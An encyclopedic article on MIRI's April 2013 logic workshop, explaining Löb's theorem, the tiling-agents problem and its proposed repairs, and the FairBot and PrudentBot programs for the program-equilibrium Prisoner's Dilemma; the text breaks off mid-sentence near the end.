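# MIRI's Second Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection (April 2013)

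## The April 2013 meeting and the mathematics behind it

The second MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection took place in Berkeley, California, from 3 to 24 April 2013. Its host, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence and was called the Singularity Institute until earlier that year. Twelve people took part, and most of their work concerned how a machine that reasons by proof can trust a copy of itself, a successor that it builds, or another program whose code it can read.

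"Trust" here means being able to prove that a successor will act safely. Suppose a machine acts only once it has proved that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor may be faster and will meet situations that nobody can list in advance. It needs a general argument that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, that whatever it proves is true, and that what it does will therefore be safe. The second step is difficult because, if both machines use the same proof system, the first must prove that whatever its own system proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits when it can do so.

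Patrick LaVictoire, one of the twelve, later wrote an introduction to the theorem for MIRI. He says so many of the institute's papers cite it because it shows, in simple form, the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints this short answer.

### Proofs about proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, so checking a proof is mechanical. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number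 has it.

PA is only about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to express statements about proofs in arithmetic. He gave every formula and every proof a code number. "The number p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x" is then a relation between two numbers, and PA has a formula for it. For any formula φ, adding "there is a p such that" to the front and using φ's code for x gives a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when φ has a proof. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ.

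"PA proves φ" is a statement about PA, made from outside it, while □φ is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not be able to prove. Mathematicians are confident that everything PA proves is true, and if they are right, every sentence of the form "□φ implies φ" is also true. These sentences, one for each φ, make up the soundness schema. A machine reasoning in PA would need them as theorems to conclude in general that it can rely on any statement that has a proof.

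### Löb's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem turns on a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. PA cannot prove that sentence, which is therefore true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the reverse case, a sentence equivalent to its own *provability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* tells how Löb answered three years later with a more general result:

**If PA proves "□φ implies φ", then PA proves φ.**

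Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition by construction, so PA proves it. More generally, PA can prove the instance of the soundness schema for φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the instance useless. The same holds for stronger theories of the usual kind, so choosing better axioms does not help.

The proof needs three facts about □:

- **First fact.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. Given an actual proof, PA can verify the arithmetic that shows it to be one.
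- **Second fact.** PA proves that □(φ → ψ) implies (□φ → □ψ). A proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ join into a proof of ψ.
- **Third fact.** PA proves that □φ implies □□φ. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem of PA.

The argument also needs a self-referential sentence. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that, for any property of formulas that arithmetic can express, PA proves some sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. For a given φ, let L be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

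1. PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. PA therefore proves the left-to-right half, L → (□L → φ), and by the first fact it proves □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. Two uses of the second fact distribute the box over the arrows: PA proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. By the third fact, PA proves □L → □□L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give □L → □φ.
6. By the assumption □φ → φ, PA proves □L → φ.
7. But □L → φ is the right-hand side of step 1, so PA proves L.
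8. By the first fact, PA proves □L.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give φ.

The assumption is used only at step 6, and the earlier steps hold for any φ. L resembles an old puzzle sentence, "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which a few innocent-looking steps prove that Santa Claus exists. L has "provable" in place of "true", which blocks the same argument in arithmetic. The reasoning reaches "if L is provable, then φ is provable", but it still needs a step from "φ is provable" to φ. Self-trust supplies that step, and with it PA would prove any φ.

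Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "□(0 = 1) implies 0 = 1" is equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which is the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel proved this in 1931. Löb extended the result from contradictions to every sentence that PA does not already prove, and "the successor's next action is safe" is usually such a sentence. Adding the missing soundness statements as new axioms gives a stronger theory, but Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

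Löb also showed that PA can prove a version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. In the 1970s logicians built a logic of provability, GL, around this formula, and in 1976 Robert Solovay proved that it captures everything PA can prove about □ using only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. An algorithm can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, but no algorithm can do this for PA. That makes GL convenient for working out what programs will do when they act on proofs about one another.

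### From four people to twelve

The April meeting grew out of a smaller workshop held in Berkeley from 11 to 18 November 2012, attended by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Christiano came with the idea that a system which cannot define truth for its own statements might still assign them probabilities and hold consistent beliefs about those probabilities. In his post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky recalled that the group spent the next week proving that successive versions of the idea either could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI. A workable version emerged a day after the workshop was due to end, though a comment under the post puts this on the last day, when only Christiano and Herreshoff had the energy to come into the office. Yudkowsky thought the week would have produced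 only more impossibility results if the four had not had a reason to expect a positive answer, which was that a rational agent ought somehow to be able to reason about itself.

They ended with a proof that suitable probabilities exist, but no method for computing them. Yudkowsky said explicitly that this did not solve the problem Löb's theorem poses for AI. Solving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. In its 7 March 2013 announcement of the second workshop, MIRI mentioned a possible way around the theorem that nobody had yet explored. The April participants were to work on Gödelian obstacles to reflection and on decision procedures for agents that reason about themselves.

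MIRI was changing course at the time, and celebrated its "relaunch" with a party in San Francisco on 11 April. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, published on 13 April during the workshop, explained why research on AI strategy would take only a minority of the year's research budget. Few people could do such work well, money could not easily buy more of it, and mathematics won academic attention more readily. MIRI's mathematics had recently drawn such attention. Luke Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* (2013) that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on the draft of the November result within hours of its release.

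That was also the last day of the workshop's first part. The announcement divided the three weeks in two. From 3 to 11 April the original four were to work with eight newcomers, and from 12 to 24 April the four were to carry on alone. The newcomers were:

- Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, of Oxford University
- Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan, of UC Berkeley
- Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor, of Stanford University
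- Benya Fallenstein, of the University of Vienna (documents of the time spell the first name Benja)
- Patrick LaVictoire, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison

MIRI's *Research Workshops* page, which covers the series up to 2018, lists the same twelve people. It gives Fallenstein's affiliation as Bristol, as it does for the July 2013 meeting. Vienna is more likely to be correct for April, since the announcement dates from the month before.

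Another version of *Research Workshops* contradicts this list. Its entry for 3–24 April has the title of the third workshop and only eight names, including Abram Demski, Jonathan Lee and Will Sawin. Christiano, LaVictoire and five others are missing. The same page lists the same eight people for the third workshop, in July. The description under the names is still the April one, and it credits the participants with improving on LaVictoire's earlier work, which would be odd if LaVictoire had not been there. The list of April participants in the first footnote of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* matches the announcement. Somebody almost certainly pasted the July heading and list into the wrong entry.

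### The results, and the workshops that followed

MIRI credits the April workshop with three pieces of progress:

- The participants found a better version of November's probabilistic reflection principle, a rule by which a system knows its own probabilities to within any margin but not exactly.
- They extended LaVictoire's earlier work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, which led to the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.
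- They improved parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's method for letting an agent approve successors as strong as itself in spite of Löb's theorem.

All three built on existing work, as did the tiling paper. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that presented the paper, attributes the research to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, with substantial refinement in November 2012 and further refinement in April 2013.

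Four more workshops followed in 2013. The third workshop, from 8 to 14 July, addressed the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its main result was that if a method becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this test", it can drive the probability of some true statements of the next degree of complexity ("for every number there is another such that...") to zero. The fourth workshop, in September, covered decision theory and built on the April work on cooperation. The fifth met in Oxford in November.

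Fallenstein noted in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) that earlier results had taken quite a while to appear even as drafts. Participants at the sixth workshop therefore set aside time to write during and just after the meeting, and produced seven short, admittedly rough write-ups. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute received 227 serious applications to attend its workshops between June and December. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. MIRI had had little or no earlier contact with about half of the 23.

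MIRI went back to experienced participants for the seventh workshop, in May 2014. It invited nine to work on decision theory and tiling agents, seven of whom had been at the April 2013 meeting. The eighth workshop did not take place until mid-August 2016, and in the meantime MIRI ran introductory workshops for newcomers. Two weeks after the eighth, it began a separate series on machine learning. The ninth and last workshop under the original title took place from 11 to 13 November 2016. Five of the April 2013 participants attended. Four of them (Critch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Taylor) had been newcomers in 2013 and now listed MIRI as their affiliation.

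## Self-modifying agents that must trust their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released the draft of *Tiling Agents* in June 2013 and revised it that October. They call an agent "tiling" if its rule for acting allows it to build an unlimited series of similar successors with the same goal. The name refers to this repeating pattern.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* and the discussion below it, Yudkowsky explained why such an agent might need something like mathematical proof. A self-improving AI might rewrite itself a billion times, so even an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster per rewrite would make disaster almost certain. Tests on sample problems cannot reduce the risk per rewrite much further, whereas a chain of proofs is as reliable as its axioms, however long the chain is.

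### A proof before every action

The agent in the paper has a goal and a theory T at least as strong as PA. It performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, which here means that it either achieves the goal or leaves things undisturbed. In the paper's example, the goal is for the numbers in two registers to sum to 8 and multiply to 12. The agent can prove that writing 2 and 6 achieves this, so it may write them, but it may not write 3 and 5 because their product is 15.

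Now suppose that this agent, the parent, considers building a child with the same goal, theory and rule. Building the child is an action too, so the parent must first prove it safe. The obvious proof starts from the child's program:

1. The child performs an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So, for every action b, if the child performs b, then □(b is safe).
3. So, for every action b, if the child performs b, then b is safe.

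The parent cannot infer line 3 from line 2. It would need to prove "□(b is safe) implies b is safe" for every b, and these statements belong to the soundness schema for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves such a statement only for actions that it proves safe, so a consistent T cannot prove it for the action of writing 3 and 5. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, an agent that reasons by proof seems able to trust only successors whose theory is weaker than its own.

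With two registers, the parent could work out for itself that the child will write 2 and 6, without relying on the child's proofs. It cannot do this for a child meant to be cleverer than its parent. In a comment under Fallenstein's 2012 post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky reported turning this point into a rule during the April workshop. Under this rule, which he named the Vingean principle, the child's actions and sensor readings may appear in the parent's reasoning only in general statements, such as "for every action b". A parent that went through the cases one at a time could approve only a much smaller child.

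### Chains that end and chains that collapse

The parent can trust a child whose theory is weaker than its own. Fallenstein's post illustrates this with a game. The player starts with a score of one, and in each round an adversary presents a program. The player can take the winnings, double the score or self-destruct. Doubling hands the next move to the program just presented, so the player should double only if that program will never self-destruct or hand control to one that might.

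AI(n) is a player that reasons in PA with n layers of soundness, where each layer is the soundness schema for the theory below it. AI(7) can prove that AI(6) is safe to accept because its theory includes the soundness schema for AI(6)'s theory, but it cannot prove the same about another AI(7). AI(6) can accept AI(5), and so on down to AI(0), which has no layers left.

Starting with infinitely many layers does not help, because logicians number such layers with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. Each generation also loses mathematical ability. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that grows new ones after each cut. For each particular height, PA proves that the player always beats hydras of that height. PA with one layer of soundness can prove this for all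 heights at once, but PA alone cannot.

One might instead let each theory vouch for the next in an endless sequence. T₀ consists of T and the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ consists of T and the soundness schema for T₂, and so on. No theory vouches for itself, so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. But the theories are all built alike, and T₀ can exploit this:

1. Adding 1 to every index in a proof in T₀ turns it into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove that this always works.
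2. So, for any φ that does not mention the theories, T₀ proves "if T₀ proves φ, then T₁ proves φ".
3. T₀ has the axiom "if T₁ proves φ, then φ".
4. T₀ therefore proves "if T₀ proves φ, then φ".
5. By Löb's theorem, T₀ proves φ.

Since φ can be 0 = 1, T₀ is inconsistent.

### Herreshoff's guarded sequence

Herreshoff repaired the endless sequence by adding to each axiom a condition about a much stronger theory, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. When T is PA and the stronger theory is ZF, the axioms of Tₙ become "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ".

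If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the condition holds for every n, and a calculation confirms it for any particular n. Each theory can therefore prove its own condition and trust the next theory in full. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for *every* n, which it would need to show that raising the indices always turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. The argument for the collapse therefore fails.

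To see that the repaired T₀ is consistent, suppose it proved a contradiction. The proof would contain a first false line, which would have to be one of the new axioms because the axioms of T are true. For that axiom to be false, the condition must hold at 0 and T₁ must prove something false. T₁'s proof would then also have a first false line, so the condition would hold at 1 and T₂ would prove something false, and so on forever. The condition would hold for every number, which means ZF would be consistent.

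A theory only slightly stronger than T can formalize this reasoning. If T₀ contained a contradiction, that theory could also verify it and would therefore prove that ZF is consistent, which it is far too weak to do. So T₀ is consistent.

However, T₀ can still prove that *if* the condition held for every number, the old collapse would follow. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, and so that ZF is inconsistent, even though it proves of each particular number that it does not code a contradiction in ZF. An agent that reasoned this way could approve successors forever, but it would falsely believe that some number codes such a contradiction. Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of true theories, each proving the next one consistent. Consistency is weaker than soundness, and the method suits only goals of the form "no failure ever occurs".

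### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein posted the idea for the other repair on 18 August 2012 and, after a reader found a mistake in the proof, published a corrected version, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, four days later. At that stage it applied to the game against the adversary, and Fallenstein was unsure whether it would work for agents that pursue goals more generally. Participants in the April 2013 workshop adapted it to the tiling paper's model. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works on data of many types; similarly, a single theory here can stand at any level of a hierarchy.

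Fallenstein adds a symbol κ to the language of arithmetic. It stands for some natural number, but the theory does not settle which. The new theory, Tκ, has this axiom for every statement C:

**If κ exceeds 0 and Tκ proves C, then C holds with κ replaced by κ−1.**

Everything Tκ proves is true, whichever natural number κ stands for. The proof is by induction. If κ is 0, the axiom is true because its condition fails. Now suppose that all theorems of Tκ are true when κ is n, and let κ be n+1. If Tκ proves C, then C is true when κ is n. Since n is now κ−1, C is true with κ replaced by κ−1, which is what the axiom states. The axiom is therefore true when κ is n+1, and so are all the theorems.

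An agent using Tκ accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is safe for κ steps. It can approve a child with the same theory and the same rule:

1. If the child accepts a program p, then Tκ proves that p is safe for κ steps.
2. By the axiom, if κ exceeds 0, p is safe for κ−1 steps.
3. Accepting p takes one harmless step, and κ−1 safe steps follow, so the child is safe for κ steps.
4. If κ is 0, the child is safe for 0 steps, since there are no steps in which it could fail.

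The parent has now proved what its rule requires. The child can approve a grandchild in the same way, and no agent has to move to a weaker theory. Because the conclusion is true for every value of κ, the child is safe for any finite number of steps.

In August 2012, step 2 still had a gap because the axiom covered individual statements, while the agent had to reason about all programs p at once. Fallenstein added a note about being "again unsure" that the agent could accept itself. In the tiling paper's version, C can contain a variable that stands for p, and the same induction shows that this stronger axiom is sound.

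### Measuring the repairs against four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more than an endless chain. The table compares the two repairs with their four requirements.

| Requirement | Herreshoff's sequence | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| **Indefinite tiling:** the agent can approve successors without limit | Met. Every theory in the sequence includes T. | Met, for goals that fit the form "safe for κ steps". |
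| **Coherent general belief:** beliefs about all numbers fit beliefs about each one | Not met. T₀ proves the condition for each number but denies that it holds for all. | Partly met. Tκ never denies a general statement after proving every case. To conclude that something holds for all numbers because each case is provable, it needs κ to exceed 0. |
| **Trust in oneself:** the agent accepts that what its own theory proves is true | Not met. Each theory vouches only for later ones. | Partly met. The trust holds only if κ exceeds 0, and κ drops by one. |
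| **Equal trust in outside provers:** a proof counts the same whoever finds it | Not met. T₀ vouches for a machine that uses T₁, but not for one that uses T₀. | Partly met. A statement that the agent proves itself holds as it stands, while one that another machine has proved holds only with κ−1. |

Parametric polymorphism works better than the alternatives, but it is still an odd way for an agent to think. Tκ cannot prove that κ exceeds 0, since all its axioms are true when κ is 0. The agent also cannot rule out that its successors will go wrong after step κ, but it accepts them anyway because its goal gives no weight to anything after that step. It is hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that held these beliefs.

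The requirement about outside provers rules out an easier way to win Fallenstein's game. The commenter Wei Dai wrote a program that accepts any program it can prove equivalent to itself. Yudkowsky replied that all the designs of this kind he and Herreshoff had considered treated self-modification differently from other actions. Such an agent could approve a rewrite of its own code, but not a copy of itself that it had built from transistors, because the copy would be just another object in its environment.

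### One model among ten billion

A commenter named Jonah responded to the June 2013 announcement by asking why anyone should expect to learn much about real AI from this model. Jonah pointed out that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that changes how it evaluates positions based on which games it wins. To justify the research, Jonah argued, MIRI would have to show that its model was not just one of perhaps 10^10 roughly equally likely models. Jonah expected the first general AI to consist of many interacting specialised modules, with no mathematically defined goal, and thought safety research would become much easier once the design was clearer.

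Yudkowsky replied that research does not depend on guessing the correct design. He said that every program is different but ideas carry over, and that Jonah's reasoning would imply that sixty years of AI research could not have produced anything useful. He added that a paper on how an economy could build another economy while preserving its underlying prices would also be interesting. The announcement compares the paper to a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a method is far from a working chess computer, but anyone who cannot describe one is still confused about chess.

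This is a good answer to the claim that a wrong model must be useless, but it gives less reason to think that this obstacle will matter for systems that do not reason by proof. Yudkowsky conceded that the method relies on the fact that new information never invalidates a proof, which is not true of probabilistic conclusions. The draft's later chapters, on probability and on agents with limited computing power, pose problems without solving them.

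A machine-learning student in the same discussion, almost certainly the April participant Jacob Steinhardt, found most of MIRI's model reasonable but doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or could. The student suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, and Fallenstein worked out how this might apply. In Fallenstein's version, the AI has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe, and its expected future score is never below its current one. An AI that starts at 0.99 then has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, even if every step carries some risk.

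Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, and Yudkowsky asked where the guarantee about expected scores would come from. Steinhardt answered that restating the problem could suggest new rules for action, such as taking a risk only when the expected information would reduce later risks enough to make up for it.

### From the draft to a theorem prover

The mathematician Nik Weaver wrote the first outside paper in response, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver added to arithmetic a notion of "assertible" statements that does not allow the assumption that every statement either is assertible or is not. A system of this kind can, in effect, verify its own soundness. For delegation, Weaver also proposed that the second agent be allowed to think but not act. Similarly, a self-modifying machine might be free to rewrite only certain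 parts of its code. These restrictions make the problem easier by giving up the independent successors that the tiling paper was about.

Fallenstein continued to work on parametric polymorphism. Simply letting κ be an infinite ordinal gains little, since a decreasing chain of ordinals is always finite. Fallenstein found a more elaborate transfinite version that allows a wider range of goals. The original version requires a goal that splits into a separate condition for each time step. In the transfinite version, the agent can also take on a task that it must eventually complete, and choose the deadline later.

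In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the idea in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. HOL is a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic and checks them. The implementation assumes that a certain number of inaccessible cardinals exist, which are infinities so large that standard set theory cannot prove there are any. If a formula has a proof that assumes n of them, the software can derive the formula itself by assuming n+1. A user can therefore reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. The paper's example is an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a particular file.

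The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of this paper in 2016 while deciding whether to fund MIRI. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer considered the system an important milestone and the first to support such a tower of any depth in a general-purpose theorem prover. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a real self-updating program, and they seemed not to have built the working proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

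Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were more doubtful about the work's relevance to safety. One expected the obstacle to disappear for systems that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, but still rated the work about as promising as other safety research. The other rated it less promising than usual because future AI would probably rely on heuristics (rules of thumb). This adviser also suggested that an agent could avoid the obstacle more easily by starting with enough layers of soundness for a large finite number of generations, or by improving one component at a time.

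Nate Soares replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He wrote that MIRI wanted to encourage tools for verifying systems that change themselves, and to learn what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails. Building AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He argued that heuristics approximating a method that does not work probably will not work well either. MIRI had tried improving components separately and found that it did not help, and a large finite supply of trust would treat only a symptom of the underlying problem.

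Soares also accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that people would probably never prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably escape the obstacle. A follow-on project under Kumar was making slow progress because HOL itself needed work. Soares thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to make AI safe without understanding in principle how it reasons, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

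### Later uses

Later researchers have mostly cited the tiling paper for the problem it describes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats tiling as a case of "robust delegation", alongside the problem of humans building an AI they can trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also applies to the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use. Several of these logics become inconsistent once the language allows self-referential sentences, and the paper offers two replacements that avoid this.

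As AI systems have begun to help build other AI systems, the problem has also appeared in work on language models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists tiling agents among related work, but takes its own form of self-reference from Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that can use their own descriptions. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also cites the 2013 draft. A May 2025 LessWrong post about a newer tiling result links to Fallenstein's first post.

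The June 2026 LessWrong post *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, which links to Yudkowsky's announcement, is about AI systems that keep learning after release. It recommends theoretical work on whether an agent's values stay stable as it changes, citing tiling agents as an earlier example. Many of its other proposals are experiments, forecasts and new tests, such as training a model with conflicting goals and seeing how it trades them off. It also urges developers to store what a system learns as readable text where possible, and to let people edit these memories and undo updates.

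## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that two players who meet only once will both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

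The April 2013 group worked on a version in which the players submit programs. Each program receives the other's source code before choosing, so it can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other program will do.

### Cooperating with exact copies

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing only their own. The best reply to this program is a copy of it, which gets 2 points, because any other program gets at most 1.

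This arrangement fails if the two programs differ by even an extra space. Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory, so their versions would have defected against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed this out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, a paper for a workshop at the 2014 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Running the opponent's program to see what it does also fails, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

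### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program can also look for a proof about what its opponent will do, instead of running the opponent. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described a program now called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

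Slepnev proved that when two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other cooperates, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the result in a form that also covers FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

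1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because the programs work that way.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half, so PA proves that □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both FairBots therefore find their proofs and cooperate. The theorem that stops an agent from trusting its successor is useful here because line 4 follows from the programs' design and does not depend on any general trust in PA. The programs are written so that a proof that they cooperate causes them to cooperate.

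The same kind of argument does not work for mutual defection. FairBot defects only when its search fails, and PA cannot prove that a search through all proofs fails, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and defend that view with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold could stay home or go out and infect their friends, while the virus "could" mutate into something worse but almost certainly will not. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. If the player cared about the other side's welfare, the payoffs would change and the game would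 no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In 2012 LaVictoire designed a program called Masquerade that defected against CooperateBot but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The April workshop brought LaVictoire together with the paper's five other authors. LaVictoire wrote in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the June 2013 post that announced the paper, that the group found nothing better than Masquerade until Barasz and Herreshoff had written software to compute the outcomes of matches. The workshop added a general theory of such programs to Slepnev's result, along with a better program, PrudentBot.

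PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X when both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second stops it from cooperating with CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot unless PA+1 proves something false.

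The second check needs PA+1 because of opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists amounts to showing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do but PA+1 can, because it has PA's consistency as an axiom.

Two PrudentBots that use different theories cooperate if the theory in each one's second check can prove the consistency of the theory in the other's first check. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. A reply under LaVictoire's post recommends PA for the first check and PA+n, with a large n, for the second. This lets the program cooperate with more partners without becoming exploitable.

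### Modal agents and how to compute a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, which means that their choices depend only on what can be proved about the opponent's choices against them and against simpler programs. To prevent circular definitions, each modal agent has a rank, and the simpler programs it uses must have a lower rank. FairBot uses none and has rank 0, while PrudentBot uses DefectBot and has rank 1. The program that looks for exact copies is not a modal agent, because modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that the two always behave alike.

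The logic GL can express these definitions. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □(X cooperates with FairBot). PrudentBot's second condition becomes □(if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot), since PA+1 is PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent.

A match between two modal agents gives a set of equations in which each move depends on what is provable about other moves. *A primer on provability logic* explains that such equations always have a solution, which a program can calculate, and that Peano arithmetic proves any two solutions equivalent.

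The calculation uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ holds at a level if φ holds at every lower one. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ holds there, including □(0 = 1), and the level represents the case in which PA is inconsistent. At all higher levels, "PA is consistent" holds. Each move depends only on lower levels, so one can work upwards from 0. A program's move eventually stops changing from one level to the next, and that is the move the program actually makes.

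For **FairBot against PrudentBot**:

1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only where □(DefectBot cooperates) holds, which is at level 0. From level 1 on, it defects.
2. The statement "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" therefore holds at every level. At level 0 its "if" part is false, and above that FairBot does defect. PrudentBot's second condition is always met.
3. At level 0, the remaining conditions hold automatically, so both programs cooperate.
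4. At level 1, both conditions look back to level 0, where both programs cooperated, so they cooperate again. The same happens at every later level.

For **PrudentBot against CooperateBot**:

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PrudentBot's first condition always holds.
2. The statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" holds only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent.
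3. The second condition requires this statement to hold at all lower levels. It is met at level 0, which has none, and at level 1, which has only level 0 below it. It fails from level 2 on.
4. PrudentBot's moves are therefore C, C, and then D for good.

The same method shows what goes wrong if PrudentBot uses PA for both checks. This variant still cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything is provable, and defects at higher levels. Its second condition is □(X defects against DefectBot), without the "if PA is consistent". When the variant plays itself, "X defects against DefectBot" is false at level 0, so the condition fails from level 1 on and the variant defects against its copy.

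| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| FairBot and PrudentBot, both moves | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot against itself | C | C | C |
| Variant with PA in both checks, against itself | C | D | D |

Barasz and Herreshoff's software automates these calculations. Deciding what GL proves can take a very long time in the worst case, but the software was fast enough to check the paper's examples.

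### Why there is no obvious best program

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot unless it considers third parties such as DefectBot. A modal agent of rank 0 considers only what is provable about the opponent's move against itself. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot finds the proof and provably cooperates in return. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, and it cooperates with both.

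The authors also looked for a sense in which some modal agent might be the best, and found three obstacles:

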